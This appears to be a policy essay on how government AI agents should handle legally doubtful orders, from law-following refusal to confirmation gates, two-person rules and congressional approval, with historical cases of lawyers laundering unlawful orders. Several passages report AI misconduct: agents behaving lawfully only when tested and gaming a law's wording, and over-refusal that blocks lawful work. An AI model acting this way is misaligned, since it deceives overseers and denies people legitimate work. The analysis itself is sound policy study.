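O'Keefe and colleagues could therefore probably accept a gate for doubtful orders, provided that the agent could still refuse if the answer showed the order to be illegal. Suppose the head of the agency replied that the charities were on the list because they had criticised the government. A pure gate would accept this reply as confirmation and open the audits, but a law-following AI would refuse because the reply reveals an illegal motive. Under their argument, a signature could not change the outcome when an order clearly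 breaches core constitutional or criminal law.

In their later paper, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) treat related questions as open. They ask when requiring a human in the loop is a valuable way to hold individuals accountable, and whether the government's own legal office needs reform so that biased opinions cannot enable harmful uses of AI.

### Whether developers can build an AI that refuses

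In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that legislatures could impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Spanish regulators can already fine some entities that are not legal persons, including investment funds. Her main doubt is whether developers can make an agent follow the law reliably.

One problem is that an agent that follows the letter of the law rather than its spirit may look for the closest action that the wording allows. Told that it cannot audit charities for their politics, it might find a neutral-sounding rule that selects the same ones, such as auditing every charity that spends heavily on publicity. To avoid this, the agent would have to understand what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social judgement, which O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to rely on less by choosing law over values.

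She also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which AI models detected they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. Her remedies include a benchmark to catch agents that follow the law only in some contexts, and continued monitoring after deployment.

This is a serious objection to relying on refusal alone, but it also applies to confirmation gates. An agent that only pretends to follow the law could also fail to ask for confirmation when nobody is watching. With a gate, though, each query leaves a record, so an auditor can at least notice if an agent that used to ask often has stopped.

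### How laundering works

The argument about laundering is a prediction about how people will behave. A subordinate who doubts an order asks for protection before carrying it out, and a superior or a government lawyer confirms in writing that the order is proper. The subordinate, who was mainly worried about the consequences of acting, now feels safe and carries out the order, even though it is no more lawful than before.

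The document may also change how the order looks to others. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* quotes a passage from the Calley appeal saying that the law excuses a subordinate who obeys an unlawful order unless a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. An ordinary person who has read a reassuring opinion from a government lawyer is less likely to know. The opinion can therefore make a manifestly unlawful order look merely doubtful, and a confirmation gate lets doubtful orders through.

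### Hitler's letter of 1939

In October 1939 Adolf Hitler signed a letter on his private stationery. It instructed Philipp Bouhler, who ran his private office, and Karl Brandt, one of his doctors, to authorize selected physicians to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. Hitler backdated it to 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, which made the killings look like a wartime measure. The letter was not a law, and killing patients was still murder under the German criminal code, but it was meant to protect the doctors and officials taking part from prosecution. By August 1941 they had gassed about 70,000 people.

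Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, was responsible for many disabled people under legal guardianship. In July 1940 he noticed that unusual numbers of them were dying and wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner. He also told hospitals not to move his wards without his consent and accused Bouhler of murder.

Gürtner had doubts too, and that July he pressed Hitler's officials to either pass a law or stop the killings. In August they sent him a copy of the letter instead, and he gave up his opposition. In November he showed the copy to Kreyssig, who replied that Hitler's word could not make the killings lawful. Gürtner told him that a judge who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge, and the regime forced Kreyssig out.

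In April 1941 Gürtner's successor called the country's senior judges and prosecutors to a meeting in Berlin. Organisers of the killings explained the programme, and the audience learned of Hitler's letter. The ministry told the judges and prosecutors to pass on any complaints without investigating them, and nobody in the audience objected.

Gürtner's behaviour fits the laundering argument closely. He asked for legal authority, accepted a poor substitute and then used it against someone else who objected. Kreyssig behaved as supporters of law-following AI want an agent to behave. He refused even after seeing the head of state's signature, which would have satisfied a rule that an AI get written confirmation from the head of state.

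The letter was not the only cause, however. SS units began shooting patients in occupied Poland in September 1939, before Hitler signed it. Officials also had reason to fear the dictatorship whether or not it put its orders in writing. The letter probably mattered most to people like Gürtner, who wanted the killings to have some legal form.

### The interrogation memos of 2002

In the summer of 2002, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to use harsh methods on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning. American law made torture a crime. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, CIA lawyers drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to promise in advance that nobody would face prosecution. The head of the Justice Department's criminal division refused to promise this.

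The CIA got its protection from another part of the department, the Office of Legal Counsel. The Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* describes the office as, in effect, outside counsel for the other executive branch agencies. On 1 August its head, Jay Bybee, signed two opinions, most of which his deputy John Yoo had drafted. Under one, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The other approved ten methods for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding. It left out mock burial, which the CIA had also proposed, so the review did restrain the agency a little.

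The interrogators began within days and waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. Some CIA staff present found it deeply disturbing and questioned whether it should continue. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's Counterterrorism Center, told them to keep speculation about legality out of their written messages because the most senior levels of the agency had already vetted the guidelines. The opinions had settled earlier doubts, and they also helped Rodriguez dismiss later ones that were based on what staff had now seen.

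Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, withdrew the first opinion the next year and later compared the office's power to the power to grant pardons in advance. In 2005 Congress gave interrogators a defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known that the practices were unlawful, and made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor. In 2009 the signed opinions protected the people who had acted on them, because the Obama administration said it would not prosecute anyone who had relied on them in good faith. The department's ethics office found that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced this to poor judgement, and neither man was punished.

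This is better evidence of laundering than the 1939 letter, because the request, the opinions and the interrogation followed each other within weeks, in a democracy with working courts. But it is only one programme, and orders that officials dropped after a lawyer refused to approve them would have left far less trace.

### Legal opinions in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the US military attacked a boat off Venezuela that it said was carrying drugs, then struck again and killed the survivors. In *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey (2025) considered why the military had followed an order that legal analysts called clearly unlawful. Its members may have believed that government lawyers had cleared the campaign. In November 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Office of Legal Counsel had written a classified opinion concluding that personnel who took part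 in the boat strikes would not be open to prosecution. It is not publicly known whether the people who carried out the second strike had seen the opinion or relied on it. Even a sound opinion on the campaign as a whole would not make it lawful to kill shipwrecked survivors.

Governments can also choose who gives the legal advice. In February 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top lawyers of the armed services. In *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, Moore quotes the law professor Rosa Brooks, who called this "what you do when you're planning to break the law". If any opinion from the government's own lawyers were enough to confirm a doubtful order, an administration could appoint lawyers who would write the opinion it wanted.

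In 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told officials they could ignore an Act of Congress. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property and requires the White House to preserve them. On 1 April the Office declared the Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026). The Cato Institute says the Office reasoned that a statute is void if it regulates a power the Constitution gives directly to the president. Fonzone (2026), in *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, replied that presidents had traditionally complied without serious objection and that essentially no scholar or commentator had questioned the Act.

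A group of people then sued. In May, a government lawyer could not tell the judge whether the White House would follow the Presidential Records Act before disposing of records (Foretek, *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance*, 2026). On 20 May, seven weeks after the Justice Department opinion declaring the Act unconstitutional, the court found the Act likely constitutional and ordered most of the president's staff to obey it (The Standing, *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional*, 2026).

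This case fits only part of the laundering argument, since there is no public evidence that White House staff had doubts and asked for the opinion. But it shows how an opinion can create a dispute. In March, almost any informed lawyer would have considered an order to an AI agent to delete the president's messages in breach of the Act plainly illegal, but in April the agent would have had an official opinion to the contrary. The same opinion could also be used to justify deleting a president's written confirmation of an order, which is the record a gate depends on.

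American law makes it harder for supporters of law-following AI to argue that agents should refuse illegal orders whoever signs them. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could still require agents to refuse orders resting on such an interpretation, but they want those arguments strengthened before the present Supreme Court hears them. If Congress can't require this, an agent in the executive branch might have to accept the interpretation as law.

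### What refusing every doubtful order would block

Opponents usually reply that an AI which refused every doubtful order would be making final rulings without the safeguards of a court, which hears both sides, publishes its reasons and can be overruled by a higher court. An AI that refused to audit the charities might have seen only the deputy head's one-line instruction, and its refusal would stand even if the list of charities came from a good tip.

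Refusing doubtful orders no matter who signs them could also block many lawful acts. Suppose an agency gives its AI agents 1,000 doubtful orders in a year, and 100 of them are illegal. Refusing them all would stop 900 lawful orders. If the agents instead refused only the orders they judged illegal, and were right nine times out of ten about both kinds, they would stop 90 illegal orders and 90 lawful ones, so half of their refusals would be mistakes.

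Mistaken refusals can be dangerous. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who depend on it. They also report concern that AI that complies automatically could apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate part of this reply in the original proposal. They worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country, so they suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law these agents follow. A similar panel could hear appeals against refusals, so that an agency could turn to someone other than its own lawyers. It would need to rule quickly, because a delay of months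 would in effect be a loss for the agency.

An agent's refusal also differs from a court's ruling in that it does not forbid anyone else to act. If the agent will not open the audits, the deputy head can still ask human auditors, who can decide for themselves. This answers much of the objection while an agency has enough people to do the work. But once it has replaced most of its auditors with agents, a refusal could halt the audits until a court or the legislature stepped in.

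## The case for carrying out orders without a gate

Some people think the agent should open the audits of the charities without asking about them first, even though asking, unlike refusing, would delay the audits only until someone answered. In their view, the deputy head is a lawful superior using ordinary powers. Few of them would want an AI to carry out a manifestly unlawful order. But they think that when the law is merely doubtful, government lawyers should settle the question beforehand or courts should settle it afterwards, and software should not raise it in between.

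### Who interprets the law for the executive

The American Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must take care that officials faithfully execute the laws. Supporters of strong presidential control conclude that the president must be able to tell officials what the laws mean. Otherwise two offices could read the same statute differently, and voters would not know whom to blame. President Trump adopted this view in Executive Order 14215 in February 2025, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General binding on all executive branch employees. An AI agent is not an employee, but it would be odd for it to contest a reading of the law that its human supervisor has to accept.

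This argument is weaker against a gate than against law-following AI, because the president's authority settles only questions that the president or the Attorney General has answered. Neither has addressed the deputy head's list, and a deputy head does not issue a binding interpretation just by giving an order. If the agent refers its doubt to higher officials, the question may reach someone with the authority to answer it. An agency could also give its agents every existing opinion in advance, so that they ask only about new questions.

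If an opinion already covers the order, though, a gate adds very little. An official who had the opinion on the Presidential Records Act could have taken only minutes to confirm an order to delete the president's messages. The gate would have recorded who gave the order, but the messages would still have been deleted.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Whether a model pauses before carrying out an order depends partly on the unelected company that trained it. This was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, had to decide what its AI tools could safely do.

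The same court's later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events in detail. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

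On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and accused it of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

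The government's fullest account of the vendor's influence is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Explaining this last claim, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions.

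If Michael's account is right, this was close to a confirmation gate in which a private company did the confirming. A military would understandably reject that, because an officer who needed an exception during a battle would have to wait for a businessman to answer the phone. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. In a public statement the day before the deadline, Amodei had accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

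### Two courts on the vendor's influence

The department had acted against Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the company on most of its claims, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and that the designation broke the statute. The court also rejected Michael's technical claims. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and it can't see what users type. The department and its contractors test each new model before they approve it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and was relying mainly on a loss of trust in the company.

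A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation. The majority was concerned with the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude before delivery, which had blocked tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

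The cases may have come out differently partly because the two statutes are worded differently. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The statute in the Washington case refers to "any person".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case because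 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest on the facts that matter for a gate. A vendor may have no access to a deployed model but still have shaped what it will do. If Claude stopped to ask about the list of charities, that habit could come from the same training that produced the refusals.

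### Whether a gate would give the vendor a veto

A gate checks only whether an order is lawful, whereas Anthropic barred two uses even where the law might allow them. The Pentagon would probably still see a gate as incompatible with a contract for "any lawful use", even though such a contract does not entitle the government to unlawful uses. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage constraints that may limit lawful military applications, and a gate limits a lawful order while the agent waits for an answer.

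Congress or the agency could write the gate and name a government official as the confirmer. The vendor would have no say in whether the audits go ahead and would not need to know about them. It would still have some influence over how often the agent asks for confirmation, since a model trained to flag too many orders as legally doubtful could slow down an agency whose policies the company disliked. The agency could check for this by testing the model on sample orders before deploying it.

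Leaving the matter to vendors would also produce uneven results. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. If each company decided when its own model should require confirmation, one system might hold an order that another would carry out, and an official could choose the model least likely to require confirmation. The objection that vendors have no mandate is therefore a much better reason for the government to write the rule than for having no rule.

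### The cost of delay

The campaign against Iran shows how many strikes a gate might delay. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts the system's later pace at 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, if one target in ten raised doubts, a request for confirmation would go out about every three minutes, day and night. Some targets would move away before the answer came. An enemy who worked out what makes an agent hesitate could also create doubts on purpose, for example by parking rocket launchers beside clinics.

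Courts take wartime delay seriously too. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That case was about buying software, and someone who accepts the reasoning could argue even more strongly against letting software delay an order in the field, where minutes matter more.

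But speed also makes an unlawful order more dangerous, because it leaves nobody time to leak the list or go to court before the work is done. The gate would restore a small part of the delay that human staff used to cause unintentionally.

High speed weakens the gate as well, because a person with three minutes per query can't do much legal thinking. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Opponents of gates can fairly cite this as evidence that confirmations would become a formality. But it also counts against letting the orders run with no confirmation. If people can't keep up, the military could slow the agents down or hire more lawyers.

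The harm from a delay depends on the order. A missile heading for a ship leaves only seconds to respond, while a factory will usually still be there tomorrow. The charities' accounts will still be there next month, so the pace of the war in Iran is a poor reason to hurry an audit of them. A single rule for all three would be either too slow to protect the ship or far too lax for the tax agency. A sensible gate would exempt urgent defence and make all other doubtful orders wait for confirmation.

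### Approval in advance under Directive 3000.09

If nobody has time to examine each order, officials could examine the system once, before anyone uses it. The Pentagon already does this for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It issued its policy on them, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before the military can field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate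 levels of human judgement over the use of force, and whether the weapon has worked as intended in realistic tests. Lawyers review it at both stages. Once the weapon has passed, the directive does not require anyone to confirm each attack.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons, except for the legal part. A weapon that has changed substantially has to go through the review again.

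Advance approval has advantages over a gate. Reviewers have months to study how a system behaves across thousands of test cases, whereas a duty officer sees one query at a time. Nobody in the field has to wait for confirmation. The commander who orders an attack also remains responsible for it under the law of war, even though the system was approved in advance.

The weakness is that the reviewers can't assess orders that haven't been given yet. They can establish that a weapon can tell a tank from a bus, but not whether next year's order to attack a particular building will be lawful. At My Lai, Calley's men used standard-issue rifles to carry out unlawful orders. The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an agent that recommends targets to people, let alone one that opens audits.

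The 2023 version of the directive seems to have still been in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* and complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which systems get a senior review. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and some people want Congress itself to approve AI deployments.

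Other policies have made careful advance review harder. The January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy, the board could perhaps waive some of its tests. Kane and Chaudhry note that a presidential memorandum in June repeated the demand for speed. The memorandum listed the reliability and lawfulness of AI among its main aims but named no office to ensure them and provided no money. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

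### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

Approval in advance depends on the department taking its own rules seriously. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later added six broad tenets and a plan with 64 tasks, all under the name Responsible AI. For a report in October 2026, GAO asked ten Pentagon components about one AI use each; the department had counted 378 uses by February. Four components said their project had no requirements that matched the tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials acknowledged that projects don't always closely follow the guidelines.

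*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The office is under the department's chief AI officer, who since August 2025 has answered to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's job is to develop new technology quickly.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are, and a project with no matching requirements may not have broken any law. A defender of advance approval could also reasonably reply that the Pentagon should fill the seven empty posts before adding a new procedure. But until it does, the claim that reviewers have already checked is a weak answer to an agent's doubt about a particular order.

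At the tax agency, reviewers could approve the audit agent after testing it on thousands of old returns, without ever seeing the deputy head's list. But they could make a confirmation gate a condition of their approval. The agent might be free to audit anyone chosen by the agency's usual selection system, but have to ask about any list an official had typed in by hand.

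## The case for a second person outside the chain of command

An audit agent that asks about every typed-in list still needs someone to answer. An agency head who wants the listed charities audited will probably confirm the order whether or not it is lawful, so the agent learns very little from the confirmation. Lawyers in another department may not be much better. The CIA got its 2002 interrogation opinions from the Justice Department, but both worked for the same president. Some people therefore want an independent confirmer who gains nothing from the order and whose job does not depend on anyone who wants it carried out.

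By that standard, a senior auditor from another division is a poor choice, because the head of the agency has power over the auditor even if the deputy head doesn't. A judge would be much better, and an inspector general might be too. Inspectors general investigate misconduct in a department and report to Congress as well as to the department's head.

### Two keys for one missile

The two-person rule is best known from the handling of American nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon or its critical parts, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The military screens both for reliability and keeps checking them while they hold the job.

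Missile crews work the same way. When a launch order arrives, two officers in an underground launch centre both compare its code with sealed codes that they keep locked up. If the codes match, they turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A launch normally also needs a second crew, in another centre, to do the same. A deranged or bribed officer therefore can't fire a missile alone.

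Launch codes confirm that the order came from someone entitled to give it, but not that the attack is lawful. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

### A president who needs nobody's consent

The US president alone can order a nuclear attack. A president with enough time would probably consult the defense secretary and senior commanders. None of them has to approve the order, although many people wrongly believe the defense secretary must. The president carries a code that proves their identity to the Pentagon, and the order then goes down to the crews.

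Officers may refuse an unlawful order, as Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he didn't know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that the president could replace a commander or defense secretary who resisted. The legal check therefore depends on people whom the president can remove.

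In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring two certificates for any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was lawful. This would separate two questions that can easily be confused when crews rely on their keys. But presidents choose their attorneys general and can dismiss them. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further by barring a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

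Requiring two approvals from within one hierarchy can establish that an order is authentic, but checking whether it is lawful takes someone with separate authority. At the tax agency, approval from both the deputy head and an auditor would show that no hacker or rogue clerk had typed in the list. This helps because an AI agent may be easy to fool with a forged instruction. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a call to the prison doctor would have exposed the warden's forged note. But if the deputy head did send the list, to punish the government's critics, a second employee who checks only its source will correctly approve it.

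### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, for example by a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must record who they were. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

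The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. A government could therefore drop the second person in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or deportation. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for this group of AI systems until 2 December 2027.

Even where it applies in full, Article 14(5) deals with a factual question. The two people check whether the man on the camera is the man in the database, not whether he should be in it, and they may sit at neighbouring desks and have the same boss. The equivalent at the tax agency would be two clerks confirming that the agent had found the right charities. The useful part for a confirmation gate is the word "separately", because a second person who only reads the first one's conclusion may add very little.

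### Keeping the White House out of tax audits

American tax law brings in an outsider. In 1998, Congress passed section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, the staff of their executive offices or most Cabinet-level officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The law exempts the attorney general and makes narrow exceptions for some written requests, such as a taxpayer's own request that an official only forwards.

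Any IRS officer or employee who receives a forbidden request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, whose office is in the Treasury but outside the IRS. Making such a request wilfully, or failing to report one, can bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison.

Section 7217 is stricter than a confirmation requirement, since no signature can make a request it prohibits lawful. It does not cover a deputy head of the agency, who may ask for audits, so it does not apply if the deputy head drew up the list of charities from a data match. But if a White House aide read out the names over the telephone, the aide has probably committed a crime and the deputy head had a duty to report it.

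The agent should therefore ask whether anyone outside the agency requested these audits. If someone in the White House did, the deputy head would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or lie on the record. Any of these responses would be much more useful than a reply that the order stands. An answer would also give a later investigator a specific statement to check against phone logs and emails.

One problem with relying on section 7217 when the auditor is an AI is that the reporting duty falls on officers and employees, and an AI agent is neither. A human auditor who learned of the telephone call would risk prison by keeping quiet, but the agent could ignore it without breaking this law. As agents replace auditors, fewer people will be able to notice a forbidden request. Congress could fix this by requiring the IRS to build agents that automatically report such requests to the inspector general.

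The second problem is that the people running the agency may be among those the law forbids to request audits. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became acting head of the IRS in August 2025. That October, Frank Bisignano became its chief executive while remaining head of the Social Security Administration. Section 7217 covers the other post each man held. Read literally, it barred both from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer, so an AI agent that asked either of them to confirm a doubtful audit order would have been asking someone who could not lawfully have requested the audit.

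### Asking Congress first

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal published in May by the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, would make Congress the outside party. Congress would first identify the government functions most open to abuse, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases, and ban the use of AI for them. The president could then request an exception for one system by sending Congress a detailed description of it, including its safeguards, who may use it and for what. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to allow that system, and the ban would still apply to all others.

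O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's power to confirm department heads. The Senate never had time to confirm every clerk, and no single clerk could do much damage. But if a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design will matter at least as much as who runs the department.

The proposal also addresses a weakness in law-following AI. O'Keefe accepts that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. Congress can't write a rule for every gap in advance, but its members can examine a particular system and decide whether they trust it, much as they question a nominee about past conduct.

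O'Keefe suggests that Congress give some approvals in advance, so that not every system needs a separate vote. These would cover testing and development, since agencies would otherwise have nothing to show Congress, and perhaps also narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many civil servants. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

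He thinks approval might be needed for uses such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops at home. His examples don't include civil tax audits, but he does not attempt a full list, and his main reason for choosing criminal cases also applies to audits. An AI that searches everyone's records will find thousands of real offences, and a malicious government could pursue only those of its opponents. Each case would look sound by itself, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

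However, Congress would be voting on a system, long before the deputy head typed in the list. The Pentagon's advance review of autonomous weapons has the same limitation. The proposal would help most if Congress used it to require a check on individual orders. For example, Congress could approve the audit agent on condition that every hand-typed list goes to the inspector general before any audit begins. O'Keefe suggests that for especially risky systems, breaking any of the conditions could void the whole approval. An agency that quietly switched off the check would then lose the right to use the agent.

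### The 2027 defence bills

Congress is considering smaller steps in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The House committee's draft for 2027 would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), the updated policy would have to include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. The draft also calls for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or supports planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

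The Senate committee's more detailed draft, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write the Pentagon's two-stage review of autonomous weapons into law and put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of both stages. Each verification would last three years. The draft would also extend these rules to AI that helps choose or validate targets for lethal attacks, but an exemption for autonomous systems that are not weapons makes it unclear which systems the rules cover.

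The official named in this clause is not independent. The under secretary, Emil Michael, would be certifying the kind of system he is supposed to deliver. The Pentagon's current directive requires approval from the under secretary and two other senior officials. Under the draft, one of those two others, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would only have to be consulted. The defense secretary could also choose someone else to do the verifying.

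Another clause in the draft would require regulations that make every decision to start or end the use of force attributable to human commanders and operators. That would help investigators afterwards, but everyone they identified would belong to the chain of command that gave the order. The draft would also forbid the department to use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This would guarantee that a human makes the decision, but the president would still make it alone.

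Outsiders mostly hear about the Pentagon's decisions afterwards. Basumallik and colleagues describe a clause in the 2026 act that requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days if it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length. The committees can complain or hold a hearing, but by then the military may already be using the weapon.

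None of the 2027 clauses had become law by mid-October. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on taking up its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

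### Delay and secrecy

That record suggests that Congress might be slow to give confirmation. The defence bill is one of the few it passes every year, yet the Senate had made little progress on it in four months. AI companies release new models many times a year, so Congress might approve a system just as its makers replaced it. O'Keefe would let Congress permit certain changes in advance, such as security fixes, while forbidding riskier ones.

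He considers congressional gridlock perhaps the strongest objection to his plan. He answers that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the soldiers' daily rations. This answer is only partly convincing, because under his default ban a deadlocked Congress would keep out useful systems as well as dangerous ones, and an opposition party could withhold its votes for reasons unrelated to the AI.

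The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override the executive without passing a bill and presenting it to the president, so a faster vote by a single committee would not be enough.

An outsider who reviews individual orders can be much quicker. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to intercept someone's communications normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. In an urgent case the minister can go ahead first, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and the interception must stop if the commissioner refuses.

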